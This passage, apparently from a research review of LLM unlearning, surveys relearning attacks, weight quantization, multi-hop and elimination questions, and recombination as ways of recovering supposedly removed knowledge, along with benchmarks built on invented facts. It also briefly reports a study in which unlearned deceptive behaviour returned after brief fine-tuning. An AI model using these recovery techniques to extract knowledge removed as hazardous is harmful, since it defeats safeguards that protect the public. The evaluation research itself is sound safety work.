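| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| JensUn, half as many steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |

Unlearning had not simply broken the full JensUn model, since a language model judged its general answers to be about as good as the original model's. However, the last row shows that tests run straight after unlearning can mislead. The two JensUn models looked equally good at that point, and only training on related events revealed the difference.

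Singh and colleagues also ran a held-out test, in which they trained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics and asked it the 60 questions from the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of training, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In another test, they unlearned the Salem topic and retrained the model on some of its 20 questions. The model answered none of the other 18 questions after retraining on 2, 1 of the other 15 after retraining on 5, and 1 of the other 10 after retraining on 10.

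These scores are low, but Singh and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the topics, so 9 out of 60 could be leftover knowledge or what any model would score with so many versions of each question. They also ran the held-out test only on JensUn. If a model unlearned with gradient difference had recovered most of its answers under the same training, that would have shown the test was strong enough to find hidden facts. The Salem samples are also so small that one correct answer out of ten is compatible with a true rate above 40%.

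### When the score misleads

A model may regain little because it has little left to regain it with. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for such cases by measuring how unlearning changes a model internally. For every weight in the parts they measured, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts C, which shows how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. These averages form a long list, F. They then compare the original weights θ with the unlearned weights θ′:

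shift(C) = ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖

On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU produced shifts of 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on related biology and cybersecurity text that the model should keep, and 0.2% on general text. So it affected the related text almost as much as its target. Gradient ascent shifted general text by 15.3%, more than it shifted the target.

Ataee and Triantafillou then trained 11 unlearned models on a small sample of the forget documents, with the same amount of training for each, and measured how far their WMDP scores rose:

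| State of the model after unlearning | Number of methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed on the target, general text mostly intact | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damaged throughout | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

RMU, in the middle group, regained 27.4 points. The gains in the last column are near zero for the first and third groups because the first had hardly forgotten anything and the third had collapsed. A gain near zero is a sign of resistance to relearning only if the model's score on the target was low before retraining and its general abilities are still intact.

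The size of RMU's gain is less certain than the warning. Ataee and Triantafillou trained the models on documents from the forget set, so the models may have learned some of the answers afresh. The researchers also used only one strength of training, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much strength matters. Very weak training recovered nothing and very strong training destroyed the models, so only strengths in between are informative about unlearning. With one form of training, no model regained anything, not even the one that had learned only the retain set.

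Gains are also hard to compare when models start from different scores. If one model rises from 30% to 60% and another from 50% to 65%, the second gains less but ends up with more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods when the unlearned models have nearly the same accuracy, and relies on held-out accuracy after relearning to judge how much knowledge the model has.

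A rising score can also mislead. In a small 2026 project, a researcher trained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. This is strong evidence that RMU had left the knowledge in place. The version unlearned with gradient difference also rose, from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score rose too, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Training on mathematics had apparently repaired a broken model, so the biology score alone is weak evidence of what unlearning had hidden.

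RMU did much better in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where unrelated training raised the model's score by only three points. The two experiments differ in the model, the forgotten material and the type of question. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a slight preference for the right option, whereas Singh and colleagues required the model to produce the answer.

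The researcher on the 2026 project also checked whether recovered answers reflected real knowledge, mainly after a different intervention that removed one pattern from the model's internal activity without any training. For two versions, the researcher had the model write out its reasoning on questions where its choice had changed. Only 40% of the explanations supported the correct answer in one version and 47% in the other. The rest contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the mathematics training gave similar results.

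Those percentages probably understate the recovery. Even on questions that the same unlearned models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations supported the answer, so much of the confusion came from the damage that unlearning had done to the models' writing and reasoning. Still, choosing the correct option is weak evidence that a skill has returned. In long multiplication, for example, a tester would want to see the intermediate rows as well as the final answer.

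### Would relearning a few steps bring back the rest?

No published experiment appears to test whether retraining a model on one step of an unlearned procedure also restores the other steps. For example, researchers could take a model that has unlearned long multiplication, retrain it to write the first row, and check whether it also starts the second row with a 0. Lee and colleagues retrained their models on complete multiplication and division problems, and the held-out tests described here use separate facts.

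The nearest case is the removal of a deceptive behaviour. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) measures how often the behaviour returns on new items after a model trains on a few examples of it. After unlearning with the paper's main method, one model showed the behaviour on 2% to 3% of new items when trained on ten examples and on 88% when trained on 25.

That jump alone does not show whether the behaviour was hidden or newly learned, because training on examples of a behaviour also teaches it. The same applies to skills.

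Roger is fairly optimistic about removing skills. He argues that writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function requires knowing certain patterns, so a model could unlearn these much as it unlearns facts. But Deeb and Roger exclude abilities such as coding from their held-out test, because it is hard to divide a skill into two groups of items so that neither group provides information about the other.

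The steps of a procedure are even more closely linked. A pupil who relearns carrying in the first row can use it in the second. Someone who knows that a recipe involves mixing dough and later cooling the loaf can guess that baking comes in between. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually make similar inferences in StepBench's missing-step test. If a held-out step returns after relearning, the model may have recovered it or inferred it from the others.

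A reader of Deeb and Roger's work raised a similar objection even for facts. The reader suggested that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap so distinctive that the model could fill it from a few facts. Roger replied that a gap so easy to fill would offer little protection anyway. That is a good answer for a developer worried about misuse, but it does not settle whether the weights still held the information.

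Comparing the unlearned model with an oracle given the same training would help, since the oracle could also infer the missing steps. If the unlearned model did better, that would point to leftover knowledge. But if the steps are easy to infer, both models will score well and the test can show little difference between them. Arbitrary details, such as sifting the flour exactly five times, are harder to infer and so come closer to the independence the test needs. However, they are also the parts of a procedure most like isolated facts, and a model could recover all of them without regaining the ability to decide what to do next.

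## Rebuilding a procedure from facts that were kept

Even an oracle model that has never seen long multiplication may work out 23 × 14 from what it knows about tens and ones. This is recombination, or rebuilding a removed procedure by reasoning from facts the model kept or the user supplied. If recombination is usually possible, removing a procedure while keeping its component facts achieves little, however good the unlearning method is.

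### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make this argument with an example about animals. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest facts a model has, and theorems, which follow from them. The example has six axioms: an animal may have ears, have eyes, have a tail, be big, be striped or gallop. Three theorems combine them:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
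- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model keeps all six axioms because it needs them for cats and zebras. If a user then asks about "a big, striped cat", the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Deleting "striped" could prevent it, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

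Applied to procedures, the argument runs as follows:

1. The unlearned model still has the component facts.
2. It can reason with them.
3. The procedure follows from the component facts and a description of the goal.
4. Therefore a user can still get the procedure from the model, even after perfect unlearning.

The argument is damaging because no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw a tiger, and a user can tell even that model what a tiger is. It does not affect privacy requests, which concern particular records. Shumailov and colleagues support the argument with reasoning, not experiments.

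In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about abilities. They argue that a single fact may be stored in a fairly small part of a model, but an ability arises when the model combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. A harmful ability can therefore emerge from pieces that all seem harmless. They also warn that a model that loses one way of reaching a goal may use another. For example, a model that can't do long multiplication could still calculate 14 × 23 by adding together 23 fourteens.

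Deleting the components as well would remove far too much. Bogen and colleagues give the example of stopping an image generator from drawing Spiderman. A developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but hardly anyone would want the resulting model. In arithmetic, the equivalent would be deleting the multiplication table to prevent long multiplication.

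### Does the procedure follow from its parts?

The tiger example makes recombination look easier than it often is. "A big, striped cat" is the full definition of a tiger, so the user has supplied what the developer removed. The equivalent for a recipe would be typing in the steps. A developer worries more about a user who knows only the goal and needs the method from the model. The steps of a procedure also usually have an order, unlike the properties of a tiger.

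Some procedures follow from their parts. Long multiplication mostly does, and many everyday procedures also seem easy to work out. In tests by Rahmani and colleagues, most of the models could not have seen some of the procedures in training, but models were only somewhat worse at planning those.

Other procedures contain information that people found by trial and that nobody could deduce. A baker cannot work out how long a particular dough should rest just from knowing what yeast and gluten do. Shumailov and colleagues partly acknowledge this, conceding that models cannot perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone and that recombination works only if the model has kept enough of the relevant knowledge.

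A detail found by trial stops a model from rebuilding a procedure only if the model has lost that detail. The developer means to keep details that have other uses, such as the temperature at which a loaf sets, but can delete the rest without taking anything from other users. Procedures with many details that have no other use are therefore good candidates for selective removal. The protection may not last where trials are quick, though. An agent that can run software can try ten settings in a minute, while a baker has to wait hours for each loaf.

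A procedure may also have too many steps for the model to plan. Suppose it requires ten decisions, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model never notices them, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. With 99% accuracy per decision, that rises to 90%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore enable a model to complete a long procedure, so a developer cannot assume that a procedure too long for one model will be too long for its successor.

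Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes an experiment that would test this part of the argument. Researchers would make a model unlearn a scientific result, along with its lemmas, its paraphrases and anything else that implies it. They would then see whether the model could derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. Yang wants to find out whether models can make discoveries, but the same design would work for a procedure. The unlearning would have to remove the result, because a model that had only suppressed it might remember it while appearing to derive it.

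### How well models combine what they know

The premise that models can reason with their facts has become stronger over time. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a writing test called SKILL-MIX. A model receives a topic and a list of language skills, such as metaphor or a certain kind of argument, and must use them all in a very short text. In earlier work with this test, GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while the much weaker Llama 2 70B struggled with three.

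Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 14,000 texts by GPT-4 that combined one, two or three skills. They then tested it on skills that it had never seen combined during this training. The table gives the percentage of texts that earned full marks:

| Skills to combine | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 96 |
| 2 | 28 | 78 |
| 3 | 4 | 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
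| 5 | 0 | 2 |

Practice with small combinations helped the model with larger ones and with new skills. So a developer who keeps a dangerous combination out of the training data may still teach the model to combine things in general. But the model was much worse at combining skills than at using them one at a time. If it had used each skill independently with 96% reliability, it would have combined three successfully about 88% of the time, but it did so only 37% of the time. Some of this gap comes from the strict limit on length. The test is also only a rough guide to procedures, because the skills have no fixed order. These models are far behind those of late 2026.

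A developer could try to prevent recombination by weakening the model's reasoning, but this would damage nearly everything else the model does. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* reports a method that weakened reasoning by accident. The method makes the model uncertain about the first words of its answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, it achieved 93% forgetting but halved the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks. RMU preserved 99% of the original score, but it removed little of the target knowledge and left it easy to recover.

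### What unlearning still costs the user

Even if a model can rebuild a procedure from facts, the result is usually less useful than a procedure retained from training. The user may have to describe the goal more precisely, ask more questions and pay for longer reasoning. The rebuilt procedure is also less reliable, and a novice may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to models often ended up with the wrong materials or method, although nobody had removed anything from those models.

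How much this matters depends on how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A programmer who gets a faulty script sees an error message and asks again. Someone who has to buy materials and wait a week for each result can make far fewer attempts. A user can also split the work across several requests or models, so that none of them supplies the whole procedure. Unlearning therefore cannot guarantee safety, and nobody appears to have measured how much it slows people down when they try to rebuild a procedure.

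Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter users' requests and models' answers. They do not expect filters to be perfect, partly because whether a request is harmful often depends on context. They also consider explicitly teaching a model that certain knowledge is off limits, but this requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can reveal which recipes are worth looking for.

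### Facts that imply a forgotten fact

Most of the evidence on recombination concerns single facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model from which the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano has been removed. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer the removed fact from these two.

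To measure how often this happens, they made two models with 7 and 8 billion weights forget 200 facts each from YAGO, a large public database of facts. They then tested every forgotten fact as follows:

1. Ask the unlearned model about related facts that could connect the two halves of the forgotten one in up to three links.
2. Keep the facts that the model confirms with enough confidence.
3. Give these facts to another model, o4-mini, and tell it to use nothing else. It rates how strongly they imply the forgotten fact, from 0 to 5.

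The effectiveness score compares this rating f before and after unlearning:

score = average of (f before − f after) / f before

A score of 1 means that nobody could infer the facts any more, and 0 means that unlearning made no difference. Wei and colleagues also calculated the score from the model's confidence in the forgotten fact alone. Counting the related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half.

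Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because unlearning had hardly worked in the first place. In one case, the score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. In the 12 settings where the direct score was above 0.6, the related facts lowered it by 2% to 31%. So direct questions exaggerate how much a model has forgotten, but when the unlearning method has a strong effect, they exaggerate it by less than the headline figures suggest.

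Strong forgetting left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged in only two of those 12 settings. Wei and colleagues found that when a model kept its neighbouring knowledge, it usually also kept the facts that implied the target. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep component facts, because the same facts are useful to other users and to someone rebuilding the target.

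The inferences were not always strict. One model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects designed Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retained a link between the firm and Brookfield Office Properties, and the fact that this company owns the building. From these, o4-mini guessed the architect. Loose associations like these can be enough to reveal a single fact, but they are much less likely to yield a working method with its steps in the right order.

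The test also measures what a capable outsider could infer, since o4-mini did the reasoning. That suits a developer worried about determined users, but it does not show that the unlearned model could have made the same inferences itself. The ratings seem fairly trustworthy, since they agreed closely with those of three PhD students on 50 targets.

### Questions that use the forgotten fact

Multi-hop questions are a more common test, but they often measure whether a model can recover forgotten facts rather than whether it can rebuild a procedure from facts it kept. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) warned that indirect references could get around unlearning. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-step questions and alternative names can recover supposedly forgotten facts.

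*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* has the most detailed results. It uses six patterns of inference to build questions about each forgotten fact. Suppose the model should forget that Louis Joseph was a French citizen. A chain question asks which continent his country of citizenship was on, without mentioning France. An elimination question rules out all possibilities but one.

The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost with three of the six methods. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

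| Method | Model | Direct questions | Chain | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 29.3 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 17.6 | 34.1 | 17.6 |
| NPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 58.9 | 65.9 | 15.9 |
| Task vector | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 60.9 | 70.5 | 25.8 |
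| | Qwen3 32B | 69.0 | 76.8 | 31.6 |

A tester who used only direct and chain questions would overestimate how well these methods work. However, elimination questions narrow the possible answers, so a model may get some right because of the question rather than leftover knowledge. The pattern also did not hold for two methods that concentrate on particular words, which on Llama suppressed correct answers to elimination questions better than those to most other kinds of question.

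These questions require the model to use a fact it was supposed to have forgotten. To say that Louis Joseph was a citizen of a European country, for example, it has to use the fact that he was French. If it answers correctly, the fact was probably only suppressed, meaning that the model still has it but fails to state it when asked directly. Recombination works in the opposite direction, because the fact is gone and the model derives it from others.

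After unlearning by gradient ascent, storing Llama's weights at lower precision brought back 86% of the answers to direct questions and 89% of the answers to multi-hop questions that the model had seemed to forget. Rounding the weights adds no information, so the knowledge must still have been in them.

### Conclusions in an agent's memory

An agent may also keep notes about its user in an external memory, where deleting an item should be much easier than deleting it from weights. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested this with 50 long invented conversations and 135 requests to forget something. Thirteen of the requests concerned a conclusion the user had never stated. In one, the user asks the agent to forget how long they have lived in their current home, which the agent can work out from the date they moved in.

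For these 13 requests, the benchmark checks only whether the conclusion disappears. An agent gets the same score whether it keeps the source facts and stops drawing the conclusion or deletes those facts too. The test therefore does not show whether an agent can lose a conclusion while keeping its source facts, which would be the closest match to removing a procedure while keeping its component facts.

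The best combination of memory system and language model met every condition for only 1.5% of the 135 requests, and most combinations did so for none. Xie and colleagues also asked questions meant to reconstruct a deleted item from related notes, and no system earned credit for resisting more than 37.4% of them. To earn credit, a system also had to reveal the item when the conversation did not include the request to forget, so it could not pass just by having a bad memory.

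Several systems had no way to delete a note, and some stored the request to forget as another note, so many of these failures had nothing to do with inference. But the requests to forget conclusions show that there may be no stored item to delete. If the agent keeps the moving date, it can only follow a rule against doing the subtraction, and a differently worded question may get around that rule. Similarly, a model that keeps all the components of a procedure may still be able to rebuild it.

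### Cutting the paths to a fact

Deep unlearning tries to prevent recombination by weakening the supporting facts along with the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* presents a method called DUMIC, which first searches for chains of facts that lead to the target by asking the model about related people and things. It also reads possible names from the model's middle layers, which reveals connections missing from the answers. A language model then discards chains that do not imply the target. Finally, DUMIC uses a minimum cut to choose which facts to remove.

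A cut is a set of facts that includes at least one from every chain. The minimum cut is the cheapest such set:

cost of a cut = sum of the model's confidence in each fact removed

Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in Harry Potter, are siblings. The model has four supporting facts, with these invented confidence values:

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
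| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.6 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.5 |

One chain runs through Arthur and the other through Molly, and either is enough to suggest that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The developer therefore has to remove one fact about each parent. Removing both facts about Ron gives a total of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Removing one fact about Ron and one about Ginny gives 1.4 either way. Removing both facts about Ginny gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, the smallest total. This leaves the model with the facts about Ron's parents but not Ginny's.

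The researchers tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, using two models with 27 and 31 billion weights. They scored each chain as follows:

chain score = 1 if the model gets any fact in the chain wrong, and otherwise 1 − c′ / c

Here c is the original model's confidence in the fact it was least sure of in that chain, and c′ is the same figure after unlearning. If the lowest confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the score is 0.25. The table gives results for NPO with a retain set:

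| Model | Facts to forget | Average chain score | Share of neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Removing all the supporting facts broke almost every chain but badly damaged nearby knowledge. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage, but on Gemma it broke far fewer chains. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these runs.

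The method can cut only the chains it finds, and the model may be able to infer the target from a single missed chain. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books. On Qwen, the average chain score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search covered the additional targets less well. Procedures could be even harder to remove, since there are often many ways to reach the same goal.

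The chain score rises only when the model loses a supporting fact or becomes less sure of it, which is a more basic problem for a developer who wants to keep the component facts. A perfect score would mean that every chain had lost at least one of those facts. The last column of the table does not count this loss, because the researchers left the supporting facts out of the neighbouring questions.

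Measuring the harm of removing a fact by the model's confidence in it doesn't solve this. The measure favours removing low-confidence facts, which may often be obscure but can include ones that a nurse or an engineer needs. In long multiplication, the supporting facts include place value and the single-digit products, and losing any of them would harm a pupil who only wants to check a bill.

Removing a procedure conflicts with keeping all its component facts unless every route to the goal depends on some detail with no other use. Removing those details, which are part of the procedure anyway, then leaves all the component facts in place.

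## Invented procedures as ground truth for tests

To judge whether unlearning has removed a procedure and kept its component facts, a tester needs to know what the model had learned before unlearning. Nobody knows this exactly for real-world knowledge. A model may have been trained on thousands of textbooks, forum posts and programs that contain long multiplication, and nobody can list them all to train an oracle model without them.

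Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a procedure and teaching it to a model, so that they know exactly what the model learned and from where. Tests with invented facts are already common.

### Two hundred invented authors

The best-known example dates from 2024, when Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors who do not exist. The test works as follows:

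1. Fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
2. Make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The computing needed may grow only in proportion to the forget set, which rules out retraining.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model on the remaining authors only. This copy is the oracle.
4. Compare the two models on the forgotten authors, the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world.

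A model can stop giving an answer word for word and still know it. Maini and colleagues therefore calculate a truth ratio for each question q:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) / P(reworded correct answer | q)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponent corrects for the number of tokens in it. The average covers five wrong answers that follow the same pattern as the correct one. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which means the model still gives the correct answer a much higher probability. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the oracle's. Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods and judged none of them effective, because none came close enough to the oracle.

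The oracle matters because even a model that was never trained on the authors in the forget set gets some of the answers partly right. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) measures how much of each correct answer a model reproduces in the right order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on all the authors scored 0.98 on the forget set. The oracle scored 0.40, probably in large part because the questions contain the author's full name and the answers tend to repeat it. Without the oracle, a tester might take a score of 0.40 as a sign that unlearning had failed.

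Several groups have since built similar tests. *FAME* (2025) uses invented actors, and *LUME*, by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, uses invented short novels and biographies. *μ²-Bench* (2026) teaches a model 200 constructed profiles in four languages, then checks whether unlearning has also worked in four other languages. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses a particularly strict oracle, whose training repeats the original model's in the same order with only the forget facts left out.

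### From authors to procedures

All of these tests use facts or texts. There appears to be no published unlearning benchmark that uses invented procedures. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) notes that unlearning is currently applied mostly to facts about particular people and things, which is probably part of the reason no such benchmark exists.

None of the closest experiments removes an invented procedure from a model's weights. Lee and colleagues had an oracle for multiplication and division, but these are real skills. The skills that Li, Sun and Weng suppressed were also real, and nobody knows how the models had learned them. Dennis and colleagues taught models new customer-service workflows but did not try to remove them. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, remove skills from an agent's files and memory, not from its weights. Yang has not run the proposed rediscovery experiment,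 but suggests using a real procedure, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt string-search algorithm, and checking the model's program with hidden test cases.

A test with an invented procedure would be informative only if four premises held:

1. The model had not met the procedure before.
2. It really learned the procedure, and not just the examples.
3. It stores the procedure as it stores know-how from its original training.
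4. Results on the invented procedure carry over to real ones.

Without a benchmark, the evidence for these premises comes almost entirely from facts.

### Is the procedure new to the model?

Invented details can be predictable. In a first attempt, Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 in general terms for 50 invented authors and let it choose the details. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in August, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Another language model might well guess such details. For the final version, the researchers chose each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took words for the book titles from a list of real books, and the results were much more varied.

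In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) go further and invent the whole language. They train a model from random weights on only artificial sentences, each equivalent to "subject 125, property 3, value 48". Each token is used only for subjects, only for properties, only for values or only for grammar. Each subject has six properties, each with a value chosen at random from 400. A model with 31 million weights learned these facts for 120,000 subjects with 95% accuracy, after training on each fact 460 times. It cannot have learned any of them elsewhere, because it was trained on no other text.

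Novel procedures are harder to invent, because even an invented one usually consists of familiar actions. A model that has never seen a particular booking workflow can still guess that payment comes after the customer has chosen a hotel, just as models planned unfamiliar procedures in StepBench. An oracle's score would measure how much of an invented procedure a model can guess, but guessing also makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the taught model follows the procedure correctly in 95% of cases and the oracle in 60%. Perfect removal would lower the score by only 35 points, and a tester would need many more cases to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

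### Did the model really learn it?

A model can reproduce its training examples perfectly and know much less than that suggests. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on TOFU's questions and answers about fictitious authors. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.99 in the wording used for training, but 0.12 in a new wording. Training on three wordings of every question and answer raised the probability for a new wording only to 0.16.

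The figure of 0.12 overstates the problem because the answers are whole sentences, and a model that knows a fact may phrase it differently. The test on a second set of invented facts, about family relations and biographies, is fairer because it scores only the key word. The probability of that word was 0.95 in trained sentences and 0.47 in new ones, and training on three wordings raised the second figure to 0.68. The model had learned a good deal, but far less than its score on the training sentences implied.

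This gap may grow with model size. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on TOFU's fictitious authors and fitted curves to the results. They estimate that a model with ten times as many weights reproduces about 86% more of an answer when the question keeps its original wording, but only about 29% more when it is reworded. These curves cannot continue for long, because a model with 7 billion weights already scored close to the maximum on the original questions.

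A tester would have to check an invented procedure on new cases, not only on new wordings of the same examples, both after teaching and after unlearning. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", gives the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission. The model gets better at mathematics in general. If it later refuses to repeat any of those solutions, it may seem to have unlearned them, but it can keep the whole improvement. The tester would also have to check the path the model takes, not only whether it reaches the end, since some of the models that Dennis and colleagues trained completed their workflows by wrong paths.

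### When the forget set and the model's knowledge differ

If the model has learned only part of the material, the forget set will not match its knowledge. Kim, Lee and colleagues studied both kinds of mismatch in *Confess What You Know* (2026). For each of 20 TOFU authors, they divided 15 questions into three groups of five. They taught the model the answers in two of the groups and did not train it on the third.

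They then used gradient ascent to make the model forget one of the groups it had learned. In a second run, they added the group it had never seen to the forget set. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps:

| | Learned, in the forget set | Learned, left out of the forget set | Other invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
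| Forget set contains only learned answers | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Forget set also contains answers never learned | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the answers left out of the forget set became less probable, but their probability fell barely more than that of answers about other authors. Forgetting five facts about an author therefore had almost no specific effect on five other facts about the same person. In the second run, the model forgot the target facts only slightly better and lost far more of everything else.

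Kim and colleagues explain both results with a formula for a single small step of gradient ascent:

rise in loss on D ≈ η × (g_F · g_D)

Here F is the forget set, D is any other set of examples, η is the learning rate, and g_F and g_D are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their dot product is near zero and the step barely changes the loss on D. The gradients for answers the model had learned overlapped little with those for other authors, but the gradients for answers it had never learned overlapped heavily. Presumably the model had no specific memory of those answers to remove, so the training could lower their probabilities only by disturbing weights that the model uses for everything.

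The experiment used gradient ascent, which does a lot of damage anyway, so other methods may suffer less. But a similar mismatch seems likely with an invented procedure. A model might learn the common branches of a workflow and miss the rare ones. If the forget set included every branch, trying to remove the rare ones could damage other knowledge, and a tester might wrongly blame the method for poor selectivity. Any branches left out of the forget set might survive. But forgetting may spread further between the steps of a procedure, because they depend on each other more than the details of an invented author's life do.

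Kim and colleagues reduce the mismatch by asking the model about a person repeatedly and building the forget set from the answers it gives consistently. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* does something similar for its tests, dropping facts in which the model has too little confidence. Either approach would be harder with a procedure, because a model may be able to carry out steps that it can't describe, or describe steps that it can't carry out.

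### Does teaching it change how the model stores it?

People usually find real know-how in long texts that mix it with other material, while models are taught most invented facts as short questions and answers. Wu and colleagues tested whether this difference affects unlearning by teaching models the same facts in different forms and then applying the same unlearning methods. One set of facts was about TOFU's fictional authors, and the other had 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people.

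They made the unlearning gradually stronger and recorded how fast the model lost the target facts and the others, each as a share of its original level. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if the model loses both at the same rate, and higher if it loses the target facts faster. The table gives this area for the task-vector method:

| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B, family facts | Gemma 2 2B, family facts | Llama 2 7B, authors |
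|---|---|---|---|
| One wording each | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings, target facts only | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings, other facts only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Three wordings, all facts | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Passages that mix target facts with others | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Passages, with whole passages as the target | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mixed passages, with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.69 | 0.61 | – |

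Extra wordings of the target facts made them slightly harder to remove, and extra wordings of the other facts made those slightly easier to keep. Mixing the facts in a passage had a much larger effect, bringing the score close to 0.5, where unlearning is not selective at all. Giving each fact its own sentence restored much of the selectivity for Llama and Gemma, but raised the score for Qwen3 4B only from 0.58 to 0.59.

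Wu and colleagues suspect that a model which learns several facts from one passage stores them close together, perhaps all under a person's name, but they did not examine the weights. The results are discouraging for separating a real procedure from its component facts, since real texts often mix the two. They also mean that a tester could make the same unlearning method look selective or unselective just by changing how the model learns the invented procedure.

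Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether these results apply to knowledge from a model's original training. All of their models learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning. For the family facts, they used the same training objective as in original training, which makes the comparison a little more realistic. But Deeb and Roger found that invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than real facts learned in original training, which is some reason to expect a difference.

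### Training from scratch

Iofinova and Alistarh avoid fine-tuning partly because they think a model may store facts differently if it learns them late. Their model learns everything from the beginning, so they can change one thing and measure the effect on the rest.

In one experiment, researchers made a model forget a whole property by training it to give the same value for every subject. They trained it on only 5% of the subjects, mixed with facts about other properties, and it gave the new value for nearly all the other subjects too. But its accuracy on the other five properties fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. This surprised the researchers, because the model needed to learn only one simple output rule, which it could have done without changing its other answers.

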